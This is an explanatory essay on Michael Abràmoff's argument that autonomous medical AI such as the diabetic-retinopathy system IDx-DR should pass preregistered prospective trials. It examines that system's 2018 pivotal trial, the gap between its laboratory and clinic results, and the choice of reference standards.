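# Michael Abràmoff on testing medical AI: preregistered prospective trials versus retrospective studies

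## Why Abràmoff asks for prospective trials of autonomous AI

Michael Abràmoff is a retina specialist and a professor of ophthalmology and engineering at the University of Iowa. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a system from his company that analyzes photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes has eye disease, without a doctor reading the photographs. It was the first AI the agency allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. Abràmoff argues that any system of this kind should first pass a preregistered prospective trial, even if it is highly accurate on images already in a database. Such a trial enrolls patients in the places where clinics will use the system, and follows a plan that the researchers have fixed and publicly recorded beforehand.

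Abràmoff has a financial interest in the question. He founded IDx in 2010. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics, it sells the system as LumineticsCore, and Abràmoff is its executive chairman, according to McKeough in *Using entrepreneurship, and AI, to expand access to care*, an interview for the American Medical Association. In the disclosure that opens his slides for *The Bidirectional Relationship between AI and Neuroscience*, Abràmoff lists himself as the company's founder, investor, director and consultant, with patents. Four venture capital firms invested a combined $33 million in the company in 2018, as Robeznieks reported in *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*. His own product has passed the kind of trial he recommends, and a rival would have to pay for one. His reasons may still be good, but they have to be judged without relying on his authority.

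Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Abràmoff called it the most important cause of blindness among working-age Americans in an interview with Delmendo (2020), *Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Its early stages may produce no symptoms, so people with diabetes are supposed to see an eye specialist every year, but most don't. Abràmoff cited a study of insured Americans aged 10 to 64 in which 15% completed the yearly exam, and he gave Robeznieks a range of 15% to 50% across several studies. As a trainee, he had noticed that he spent many hours on people with healthy eyes, while those with severe disease often arrived too late. IDx-DR moves the exam into the primary care office, where a staff member with little training takes the pictures with a robotic camera and the result is ready during the same visit.

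An autonomous AI makes a medical decision without a clinician reviewing it, while an assistive AI informs a clinician, who makes the decision. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) distinguish the two by human oversight. Under their definition, the maker of an autonomous system is also liable for its medical mistakes.

### Two numbers and two kinds of study

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes come to a clinic, and 100 of them have retinopathy that needs a specialist. The camera fails to get a readable picture of 50 people, including ten of those 100. Among the other 950, the AI flags 81 of the 90 who need a specialist and clears 774 of the 860 who don't, so sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

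A retrospective study could easily report those figures, because it tests an AI on images or records collected earlier for another purpose, and unreadable pictures may never have been included. A prospective trial enrolls all 1,000 people, and its results must include the 50 with unreadable pictures. The same software then gets different results depending on what the clinic does with those 50. If the clinic sends them home, the AI has found 81 of 100 sick people, a sensitivity of 81%. If the clinic refers them all to a specialist, the ten sick people get their diagnosis, but 40 healthy people make a needless trip and specificity drops to 86%.

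### The argument step by step

Abràmoff's case begins with the fact that an autonomous system makes a diagnosis without a clinician checking it. A radiologist can overrule an assistive program that marks a harmless spot as cancer. But when an autonomous system reports that a diseased eye is healthy, the result typically goes to a primary care office where nobody has much experience reading retinal photographs. The patient, who may have no symptoms, goes home, and the disease goes undetected at least until the next exam. False alarms are less of a worry because the specialist who receives the patient can correct them.

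Another reason is the scale at which AI can be used. Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, estimate that a clinician sees perhaps 800 to 1,000 different patients a year, and at most 30,000 to 40,000 in a career. Clinics could use one AI system on hundreds of millions of patients, and a flaw in it would recur wherever it runs, so it could harm far more people than one doctor's recurring error. Use on that scale is still mostly a prospect. According to McKeough's article, which the University of Iowa publicized in July 2026, LumineticsCore is in hundreds of US clinics and has helped over 50,000 people. That is not far above the number of patients one clinician might see in a long career, though the system has presumably examined more people than it has helped.

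Others have since taken up both points, with a reservation. In 2026 Nichol and colleagues, in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, surveyed a panel with expertise in fields including AI, ophthalmology, law and patient advocacy. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a commentary on the study, reports that the panelists did not agree that autonomy creates wholly new ethical problems. Bias and poor access to care existed before AI, but the commentary claims that autonomy can amplify them, because errors can repeat at scale and performance can change from site to site.

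Because scale multiplies both benefits and errors, developers need to be very sure of their software, and a huge, well-chosen archive might make them so. The specific reason for a prospective trial is that an archive tests only the software, which is one part of what happens to the patient. Someone also has to take the picture, and Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues list many things that can alter it before any algorithm analyzes it, including the operator's training, the size of the pupil, the light in the room and the camera's file compression. Afterwards the result has to reach the doctor and lead to a referral. Testing should therefore match the device's intended use, meaning its intended patients, setting, operators and purpose. Abràmoff told Robeznieks that the key to IDx-DR's success was designing and testing it in primary care offices with all kinds of patients. In 2026 he similarly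 advised physician entrepreneurs that a product "may work beautifully in the lab" and still fail to fit medical practice.

Retrospective studies also let researchers adjust their methods after seeing the results. A diagnostic AI commonly computes a score and compares it with a threshold, and lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. With a stored dataset, a developer can try several thresholds, drop the images from a problematic camera or redefine the disease slightly, and then publish the combination that looks best. This can happen without any dishonesty. Preregistration puts the main outcomes on public record before the study starts, and locking the system prevents changes to its software and threshold during the study. Abràmoff told Delmendo that preregistration "eliminates many biases that easily creep in" during studies of new technology. "Eliminates" is too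 strong, since a public plan mostly lets readers see when researchers have departed from it. But the lack of rigor he objects to is real. The 2021 paper cites an analysis of 126 published studies of diagnostic accuracy, of which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis tied to the study's aims.

Preregistration and prospective design are separate safeguards. A team can preregister a study of old images, or run a prospective trial without registering it. But preregistration cannot fix an archive that the developers have already looked through, or one that never contained the failed images.

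The prospective trials Abràmoff asks for do not have to be randomized. Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues argue that a randomized trial of an autonomous system needs one group of patients whose care depends on the AI's answer alone, because if a doctor could overrule it, the trial would measure doctor and AI together. In that group, a patient whom the AI wrongly cleared would go untreated, and no one would know until the study ended. Abràmoff and his colleagues consider it sufficient to enroll one group, examine everyone with the AI and check its answers against a reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as correct, if earlier research has already linked that diagnosis to what later happens to the patient.

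### The warning from mammography

The 2021 paper's main cautionary example is computer-aided detection, assistive software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising results on test sets of mammograms, and within three years a tenth of US mammography facilities had adopted it. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues then studied its effects in ordinary practice and published the results in 2007.

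They linked records from 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State for 1998 through 2002. The data covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, of whom 2,351 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven facilities introduced the software during those years, so the team could compare their performance before and after.

| At the seven facilities | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
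|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | Yes |
| Share of positive results that were cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% | Yes |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | No |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | No |

Across all 43 facilities, overall accuracy was also lower with the software. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.871 with computer-aided detection and 0.919 without it. A likely reason is that radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. In the NIH's announcement, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), Fenton called it unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits.

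Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues summarize this as worse "outcomes" for the women screened with AI assistance, which goes further than the data. More healthy women went through recalls and biopsies, which is a harm, but the rate of cancer detection barely changed and the study did not measure deaths. It also included only 156 cancers among women screened after the software arrived, and the researchers acknowledged that unmeasured factors might explain the change.

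Later results are mixed. A 2011 study again found lower specificity with no gain in sensitivity, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. But in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues reported a randomized trial of 31,057 women in England that used the software to replace the second of two human readers. One reader with the software found cancers at virtually the same rate as two readers without it. How useful computer-aided detection looked depended on its role and on what it replaced. No test of the software on its own could have shown this, so the English result supports Abràmoff's point about workflow, although it is more favorable to the technology.

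The mammography example fits Abràmoff's argument imperfectly in two respects. First, the problem arose in the interaction between the software and the radiologist, and an autonomous system has no radiologist to distract. The example still shows that accuracy on a test set can fail to predict performance in use. Second, Fenton's study was itself a retrospective cohort study. However, radiologists in those clinics were already working with the software when the women were examined, whereas a retrospective dataset study tests an AI on images from clinics where it played no part. The argument therefore counts against relying on archived test sets to justify deploying a product, but not against every retrospective study, and the 2021 paper itself calls for continued evaluation after deployment.

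Looking back does have the drawback of coming late. By 2008, a year after Fenton's paper, 74% of US mammograms involved computer-aided detection.

### The studies he was objecting to

When Abràmoff made this case in 2020 and 2021, trials of the kind he wanted were rare. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning, the technique behind most current image-reading AI, with expert clinicians on medical images. The review found 81 non-randomized studies. Nine were prospective, and six of those tested the AI in a working clinic. Half of the test sets held 337 cases or fewer. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias, yet 61 of the 81 stated in their abstracts that the AI did at least as well as clinicians, and only 31 stated that further prospective work was needed.

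These figures cover only studies that compared AI with doctors, as of mid-2019. Nagendran and colleagues systematically reviewed how researchers designed and reported those studies and chose not to pool any results, although Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues cite the review as a "meta-analysis". Four of the six real-clinic studies were in ophthalmology, including the IDx-DR trial.

The review also describes a randomized trial of 350 children at Chinese eye clinics, in which an AI for diagnosing cataracts was right 87% of the time, against 99% for senior consultants. The same system had scored 98% in an earlier, non-randomized clinical trial. AI systems often do worse in the clinic than in the laboratory, but this system's performance fell between two clinical trials, so one good prospective result evidently does not guarantee another.

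### How firmly he puts it

Abràmoff wrote *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* with Danny Tobey, of the law firm DLA Piper, and Danton Char, a Stanford anesthesiologist. The three reviewed the bioethics literature and derived "evaluation rules" covering patient outcome, validation, reference standard, design, use of data and liability. They then applied the rules to IDx-DR and concluded that the rules explain why the FDA authorized it. This is weak confirmation, because the rules developed alongside the one success they were tested on. No earlier approval existed to guide anyone, and the three describe working through the same principles during IDx-DR's trial and authorization. IDx also helped fund the paper.

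The 2021 paper, which has three FDA employees among its authors and a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views, is softer in tone. The "rules" have become "considerations". Prospective designs "may be most appropriate" for diagnostic AI, and preregistration "should be considered". Testing should be in proportion to the risk of harm, which depends on the disease, the system's autonomy, the consequences of a missed diagnosis and the people it will serve. The authors also warn that patients can be harmed when a useful system is not available to them. This concern is serious for a disease for which as few as 15% of patients get their yearly exam, and it leaves room for lighter requirements where a mistake would do little harm.

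Abràmoff is blunter in his own slides, where he writes that the FDA's de novo route, its path for devices with no predecessor on the market, "requires a pre-registered clinical trial at arms length". He mentions generative AI once in the same slides, citing Google's Gemini as an example of deliberate bias. That remark is about fairness and doesn't address what kind of trial would suit a system that can answer any medical question a user types in.

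## The IDx-DR trial and the drop from laboratory to clinic

Abràmoff's main example of a trial "at arms length" is one his company paid for in 2017. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported that IDx-DR found 87% of the people whose diabetic eye disease needed a specialist. An almost identical version had found 97% in an earlier test on stored photographs. The drop supports his view that tests on archived data overstate how well an AI performs, but several things changed at once between the two studies.

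### How the trial worked

IDx submitted the study to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, on November 10, 2016, and enrollment began in January 2017, according to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2016). IDx therefore registered the study before enrolling the first patient, as Abràmoff recommends. A later version of the record, in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, includes a 2023 amendment that added an analysis of existing data, and much of its description repeats the published paper. Anyone checking the original plan needs the early versions of the record, or the protocol and statistical plan published with the results.

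Ten primary care sites across the United States enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none of whom had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The sites turned away people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. Existing staff operated the AI. They had to attest that they had never photographed eyes, and received one four-hour training session.

The operator took two pictures of each eye with a Topcon NW400 camera. One algorithm checked whether the pictures were good enough. After three failed attempts, the operator dilated the patient's pupils with drops and could try three more times. Another algorithm then searched the pictures for typical signs of retinopathy, such as small hemorrhages and fatty deposits, and combined its findings into a single result, either disease detected or not detected. About 65% of participants needed only one round of pictures, and 24% needed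 the drops.

During the same visit, a professional photographer took more pictures with a different camera. These covered more than twice as much of the retina, in stereo pairs that give a sense of depth. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. The photographs and scan went to the Fundus Photograph Reading Center in Wisconsin, an independent laboratory where trained graders score images by a fixed protocol. Three graders read the photographs, and the majority decided the score on the ETDRS scale, a measure of severity from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study that researchers have linked to later vision loss. The trial's target, "more-than-mild" retinopathy, meant level 35 or higher on this scale, or diabetic macular edema (swelling at the center of the retina), in at least one eye.

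To keep IDx away from the results, a contractor locked the software before the study, held the images and results in escrow, and did all the maintenance. Another firm, Emmes, managed the data and audited the sites. The graders, photographers, clinic staff, statisticians and IDx did not know the AI's outputs, and nobody analyzed the data partway through. IDx therefore could not adjust the system or the analysis in light of the results.

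The sites were finding too few people with disease, so partway through they began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The protocol allowed for this "enrichment", and a statistician triggered it without seeing the AI's answers or the gradings. Of the 819 people in the final analysis, 319 joined this way, and 101 of them (32%) had more-than-mild retinopathy. Of the 500 recruited normally, 97 (19%) had it. Abràmoff and colleagues give an overall prevalence of 23.8% and call the sample representative, but an ordinary clinic should expect a lower prevalence.

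### The results and the correction for enrichment

| Measure | Count | Raw figure | Reported figure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Usable output | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The two sensitivity figures differ because the statisticians used a regression model with a small-sample correction. In a model this simple, the correction amounts to adding 0.5 to both the number of cases the AI caught and the number it missed, which gives 173.5 out of 199, or 87.2%. The FDA's decision summary (file DEN180001), reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, labels this figure "corrected for enrichment", but according to the paper, the statisticians corrected only specificity for enrichment.

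Specificity needed correcting because people with poorly controlled diabetes are more likely to have mild retinopathy that falls short of the trial's target. An AI will probably raise more false alarms on these borderline eyes than on healthy ones, so recruiting extra people with poor control, known as enrichment, makes its specificity look lower than it would be in an ordinary clinic. This is spectrum bias, which arises when the mix of mild and severe cases in a study differs from the mix in practice. The model therefore estimated what specificity would have been without enrichment. If the model worked as described, the AI cleared roughly 91% of people without the target disease who were recruited normally and 87% of those who joined through enrichment.

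Enrichment could also have affected sensitivity, this time in the AI's favor. The AI flagged every participant at ETDRS level 43 or above, so extra people with severe disease would raise the share of cases it caught. Abràmoff and colleagues planned no correction for this because enrichment was meant to supply more severe cases. They found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, but with only 25 missed cases, the trial could have detected only a large one.

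Of the 238 people the AI flagged, 173 (73%) had the disease, and of the 581 it cleared, 556 (96%) did not. At the 19% prevalence found among normally recruited participants, about 69% of positive results would be correct.

### What the trial had to prove

Abràmoff and colleagues write in their abstract that the AI "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints", including the 85% endpoint for sensitivity. In *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, a commentary published the same day, Keane and Topol (2018) objected that the confidence interval for sensitivity includes 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of 83% could easily have produced these data.

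The trial succeeded anyway because it only had to reject the null hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The lower ends of both intervals are well above these values. The researchers assumed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, their alternative hypotheses, when they worked out how many people to enroll. To have at least an 85% chance of success at those levels, they needed 149 people with disease and 682 without, and they got 198 and 621.

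The trial gives strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75%, and its best estimate is slightly above 85%. To show that sensitivity exceeds 85%, the AI would have had to detect disease in about 180 of the 198 diseased participants instead of 173. The trial did show that specificity exceeds 82.5%, since its whole interval is above that threshold.

The trial included no doctors for comparison, so "superiority" does not mean that the AI outperformed them. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same ETDRS standard. The AI's sensitivity of 87% is higher, but the earlier studies involved different patients, so the figures are not directly comparable.

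### The people missing from the analysis

Of the 900 participants, 892 completed all the procedures, but the main analysis leaves out 73 of them. The reading center produced no complete grading for 40, and the other 33 had a grading but no usable result from the AI.

Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the AI was wrong about all 40 ungraded people. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7%, which implies that the AI had cleared about 16 of them. Keane and Topol noted that this is below the 85% endpoint, which the paper does not mention. Abràmoff and colleagues give an interval of 76.7% to 84.2% and conclude that even the worst case rules out 75%. But that interval looks too narrow. Even if all 40 had been diseased, the calculation would rest on only 238 diseased people, and a standard interval would run from about 75% to 85%, putting its lower end almost exactly at the null hypothesis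 of 75%. The FDA's summary gives the same percentages but describes the ungraded group as 35 people, all of whom had the disease.

The 33 people without an AI result matter more in practice, because every clinic will have such patients. Ten of the 33 had more-than-mild retinopathy. Under the FDA's labeling, clinics should retest patients without a result at once or refer them to an eye care provider. If every clinic does so, the missing results will not lead to missed diagnoses.

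| How the missing people count | Diseased people found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the main analysis | 173 of 198 | 87% |
| The 33 without an AI answer all get a referral | 183 of 208 | 88% |
| The 33 without an AI answer all go home | 173 of 208 | 83% |
| Worst case for the 40 ungraded people | about 173 of 214 | 81% |
| Worst case for the 40, and the 33 go home | about 173 of 224 | 77% |

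Referring all 33 would also send 23 people without the disease to a specialist, which would lower the raw specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%. The last row of the table is very pessimistic, but the middle rows are plausible. The 2026 study *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* likewise found lower accuracy when it counted patients without a usable result.

The people left out also differed from those in the analysis. Nearly half of the 73 had a clouded lens, or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those included. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of these two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. The 73 include failures by the reading center as well as by the AI, so the difference doesn't prove that the AI fails more often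 on Black patients, but it is a reason to publish the two kinds of failure separately by race.

### From 97% to 87%

The laboratory result comes from Abràmoff and Lou's *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* (2016). They ran an earlier version of IDx-DR on Messidor-2, a public collection of retinal photographs of 874 people. Three US retina specialists had already agreed on a diagnosis for each person, and the developers had not used these specialists or images in training. The target condition was moderate or worse retinopathy, macular edema, or both, which is close to the trial's target. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff used the same collection to test general-purpose models such as GPT-4o in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (2025). They describe it as containing 190 people with the disease and 684 without, with one photograph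 of each eye.

The 2016 software missed six of the 190, a sensitivity of 96.8% (95% confidence interval 93.3% to 98.8%). None of the six had severe retinopathy or macular edema. In the trial, the share of missed cases was 13% rather than 3%. The confidence intervals of the two studies don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

However, specificity was lower in the laboratory (87.0%) than in the trial (90.7%). A higher threshold in the trial might therefore explain part of the drop in sensitivity, but probably only a small part. If the AI's scores for sick and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width, raising specificity from 87.0% to 90.7% would lower sensitivity from 97% to about 95%, leaving about eight percentage points of the drop unexplained by the threshold.

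Abràmoff and colleagues expected a drop and name three likely sources, one of which is the trial's more thorough reference standard. In 2016 the specialists judged the same flat photographs as the AI, so if disease lay outside the frame, they missed it too and the AI's negative result counted as correct. The trial's graders saw a much larger area and had stereo images, which can reveal swelling even without other signs of disease.

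The trial provides direct evidence that a more thorough reference standard lowers an AI's measured sensitivity. Judged by the stereo photographs, the AI caught 37 of 38 people with vision-threatening disease (level 53 or higher, or macular edema). When the researchers also counted swelling that only the OCT scan had revealed, it caught 47 of 51. Sensitivity dropped from 97% to 92%, although the software, patients and pictures were the same. The drop was smaller for more-than-mild retinopathy as a whole, from 87.2% to 85.9%.

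Swelling also can't explain many of the 25 missed cases, since only one had macular edema that the graders could see in the stereo photographs. The AI missed nobody at level 43 or above, so the other 24 must have been at level 35, the lowest level that counts as disease. If the richer standard explains those misses, it is most likely because the graders saw more of the retina.

The authors' next explanation is that experienced photographers took the graders' pictures, while novices took the AI's. The FDA's summary describes a separate study in which three operators, using two cameras, photographed 24 participants ten times each. Only one of the 235 usable sets of pictures led to a different answer from the others for the same person, so the AI's answer hardly depended on which of these operators took the pictures. But the study did not compare them with expert photographers, and if every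 novice's picture blurs a faint lesion, the AI will miss it all ten times.

Their remaining explanation is that the trial had less selection and spectrum bias. This could matter a great deal because the AI's misses were concentrated at level 35. The classification used in 2016 puts levels 35 to 47 into one "moderate" category, so the results don't show how many people in Messidor-2 were at the low end of that range. If there were few, the same software would score very well on Messidor-2. In the trial, 160 of the 198 participants with disease had a form that did not yet threaten their vision, and the AI detected 136 of those 160 (85%). Grading Messidor-2 on the ETDRS scale would show how much the two groups differed.

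The trial does not show how much each of these causes contributed to the drop, because they all changed together. Further tests on the same participants could partly separate them. Running the AI on the experts' photographs would show how much of the drop came from the novices' pictures. Having the reading center grade the novices' pictures would show how many of the 25 missed cases had disease visible in those pictures. Abràmoff and colleagues report neither test.

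The cause of the drop affects how strongly it supports prospective trials. A retrospective study could avoid two sources of error if researchers built an archive with a better reference standard and a realistic mix of patients. Pictures taken by novices in a working clinic are harder to get without going there. Hunt and colleagues claim that a weaker reference standard like the one for Messidor-2 typically overstates performance by 10% to 30%. The drop from 97% to 87% fits the low end of that range, but it can't establish the claim because the photographers, the patients and perhaps the threshold also changed.

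### Limits of the trial

IDx funded the study, and its authors, led by the company's founder, designed it with advice from the FDA. Their affiliations include IDx and Emmes, the firm that monitored the sites. The escrow arrangement made it hard for the company to tamper with the results, but the authors were still free to decide how to present them, as the wording about "superiority endpoints" shows. Outsiders may have trouble checking their work. The authors offer the data on reasonable request in the paper, but the registry record lists "Will not share" under individual participants' data.

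The trial also included few people with severe disease. The AI flagged all 16 who had proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which abnormal new blood vessels grow, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 79%. Keane and Topol concluded that the trial could not establish how well the system finds the cases that most urgently need treatment. They also pointed out that the system will be used on patients with other eye diseases, which it was not built to find. In the trial, it gave a negative result to 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

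All the AI's pictures came from one model of camera, which Keane and Topol priced at about $18,000, and the FDA authorized IDx-DR only for that model. Two months after the paper appeared, the company announced that it would be the only autonomous AI company allowed to sell its products with that camera in the United States (Digital Diagnostics, *IDx and Topcon sign exclusive AI platform agreement for the U.S. market*, 2018). A competitor would therefore have to test its software with different equipment, which makes a direct comparison harder.

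Finally, the trial covered only part of what happens in a clinic. It tested whether novices could take usable pictures and whether the AI could interpret them, but the clinic staff never saw the AI's answers, so nobody acted on them. The researchers did not track which participants reached a specialist, got treatment or kept their sight. Keane and Topol argued that only a prospective study in which the AI's answers affect care can properly show whether patients benefit, though they accepted that a randomized trial might not always be feasible or warranted. Two years later, AAFP's *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review for family doctors, still listed as unknown whether detection by IDx-DR leads to earlier treatment or less vision loss.

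## What the AI's answers should be compared with

Errors in the reference standard distort an AI's score and can give a worse system a better score than a more accurate one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy, and the reference standard is a doctor who finds only the 66 most obvious cases and raises no false alarms. An AI that flags only those 66 people will score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity. An AI that flags all 200 will have the same sensitivity, but 134 of its correct answers will count as false alarms, lowering its specificity to 86%.

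### Clinicians as the standard

The doctor in this example is no worse than the ophthalmologists in a study Abràmoff often cites. That study, *Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Pugh and colleagues, 1993), tested several kinds of eye exam in 352 patients, using a reading center's grading of stereo photographs of seven areas of the retina as the reference standard. Ophthalmologists who looked into the dilated eye found 33% of the people with moderate or worse disease. *The sensitivity and specificity of single-field nonmydriatic monochromatic digital fundus photography* (Lin, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2002) used a similar standard with 197 patients, and its ophthalmologists found 34% of those at ETDRS level 35 or above.

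In a third study, Lawrence (2004) put the figure at 73%. Abràmoff and colleagues cited all three results in their 2018 paper, but the 2021 paper mentions only the 33% and 34%. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of "around 30–40%", based on what it calls the two available studies. Leaving out the 73% makes ophthalmologists look worse than the three studies together suggest.

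The low figures are also old, and they don't show that the doctors were careless. Specificity was 99% in Pugh's study and 100% in Lin's, so the ophthalmologists almost never reported disease that the graders didn't find. They were probably applying a stricter definition of disease than the graders, and Lin and colleagues found that the cases they missed were mainly early retinopathy. These doctors also examined patients' eyes directly, whereas many AI studies use experts who read photographs. When trained readers in Pugh's study graded photographs taken through dilated pupils, their sensitivity was 81%. The studies are good evidence against judging an AI by the diagnoses in patients' records, but much weaker evidence against judging it by a panel of photograph readers.

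Abràmoff also criticizes clinicians' diagnoses as inconsistent. According to Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues, clinicians disagree about the same patient in 30% to 50% of cases, and a clinician who sees the same patient twice gives a different answer in 20% to 30% of cases. They add that diagnoses vary between regions and drift over generations. Drift matters because doctors can use a treatment trial from the 1980s to decide whom to treat only if "moderate" disease still means what it meant then.

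The problem is real, but the cited sources don't firmly support the percentages. The sources for both ranges are Pugh, Lin and a study of how glaucoma specialists interpret visual field tests. The abstracts of the first two compare examination methods and don't report how often two doctors disagree or one doctor changes his mind. The source for regional variation is a study of laser treatment, and the source for drift is Abràmoff's own 2016 test on Messidor-2.

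### Four levels of reference standard

The 2021 paper ranks reference standards by their rigor.

| Level | How researchers obtain the diagnosis | Tested against patient outcomes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | They use the outcome itself, or a biomarker or disease grading that predicts it. An independent reading center does any grading and publishes figures on its consistency and drift. | Yes | ETDRS grading in the 2018 IDx-DR trial |
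| II | An independent reading center grades the images and publishes the same figures. | No | A reading center's grading of only the pictures the AI analyzed |
| III | Several masked experts vote or reach agreement on the kind of image the AI uses, and publish figures on their consistency. | No | Roughly, the three specialists' diagnoses for Messidor-2 |
| IV | Anything else, such as a single reader or readers without a protocol | No | One doctor's diagnosis in a medical record |

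Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues write that "there is no required level for a specific intended use". They expect riskier systems, such as a stand-alone diagnostic AI or an artificial pancreas, to face a more rigorous standard, but leave that decision to regulators. Abràmoff's company, Digital Diagnostics, is stricter. It states on its website that an autonomous AI of moderate to high risk "must be compared to a rigorous standard that correlates to patient outcomes", and presents its own trial as the model.

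A sensitivity figure means little unless the reader knows what standard the AI's answers were compared with. In 2026 the developers of AEYE-DS, a rival to Abràmoff's system, reported three prospective trials with over 1,200 patients (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). They compared the AI's answers with what they call "reading center multi-expert clinical review". To rank the two systems by their published accuracy, a reader would first have to work out how their standards differ.

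### Using a grade instead of waiting for the outcome

The 2021 paper defines a clinical outcome as an event that patients notice and want to avoid, such as loss of vision. If an AI helps to fit glasses, researchers can measure the outcome the same day, but diabetic retinopathy may take years to damage sight. A prognostic standard shortens the wait by drawing on earlier studies, in which researchers graded many eyes, followed the patients and recorded how many at each grade lost vision. A new study then needs to grade each eye only once, because the earlier research supplies the risk for each grade. This allowed researchers in the 2018 trial to enroll and examine everyone in seven months.

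Waiting for outcomes would also have required a far larger trial. IDx-DR missed disease in 25 people. At the 18.5% rate Abràmoff and colleagues now use for untreated disease, perhaps five of them would develop proliferative retinopathy within three years if none had another exam or any treatment.

Abràmoff would prefer the grade even if outcomes were easy to collect. After the AI reports disease, a specialist decides whether to use a laser or inject a drug, and the patient's eventual vision depends partly on that decision. If the AI were judged by outcomes, bad treatment after a good diagnosis would count against it. This is a sound reason to use grades when testing whether the AI diagnoses correctly. A study of whether patients see better because a clinic bought the AI, however, has to include the effects of the later treatment.

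### The argument against a randomized trial

Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues object to a randomized trial because one group's care would depend on the AI alone, and the people it wrongly cleared would go untreated. In an accuracy study, everyone also gets the reference exam. But they accept that testing an effect on outcomes will probably require randomization.

The danger they describe is real, but the trial doesn't create it. Once the product is on sale, clinics that rely on it will send home the people it wrongly clears, usually with less monitoring than a trial provides. If that risk is too great for informed volunteers, it is probably too great for other patients too.

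The care the other group would get also matters. According to the 2021 paper, if 15% of people with diabetes have an eye exam and the exam catches 85% of disease, the health system finds only 13% of cases. An AI with 87% sensitivity would find far more if everyone in a group were tested with it. The objection is strongest for people who would otherwise have seen a good eye doctor and who skip the visit because the AI cleared them. A short trial that measured whether patients reach a specialist would expose them to less risk than a longer one that measured vision loss. Researchers have since run randomized trials of access to eye exams, which Abràmoff and colleagues cite in the 2024 paper.

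### When treatments change

A prognostic standard depends on old evidence. If treatment improves, the grade may still predict what happens to an untreated eye, but doctors may need to look for a different stage or sign of disease. This happened with macular edema. The ETDRS definition relied on photographs. When drugs injected into the eye became available, researchers adopted a new definition, swelling at the center of the retina on an OCT scan. The 2021 paper calls this a desirable "shift", as opposed to drift, but it changes who counts as sick. In the 2018 trial, 19 people had central swelling on OCT, and the graders had identified only six of them from photographs.

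A new definition needs its own evidence linking it to outcomes. That evidence is harder to get once an effective treatment exists, because researchers can no longer leave patients untreated to see what happens. Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that no randomized trial has included an untreated group with center-involved edema. Part of their Level I standard therefore lacks the direct evidence that supports the rest.

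### The handheld-camera trial

The 2024 paper reports a trial that judged one AI, LumineticsGo, by two standards. LumineticsGo is a version of IDx-DR for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye that shows less of the retina and has lower contrast. Between March and November 2023, eight primary care sites enrolled 626 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and the main analysis covered 1,073 eyes from 567 of them. As in 2018, novices took the pictures for the AI, this time after two hours of training, and a contractor locked the software and held the results.

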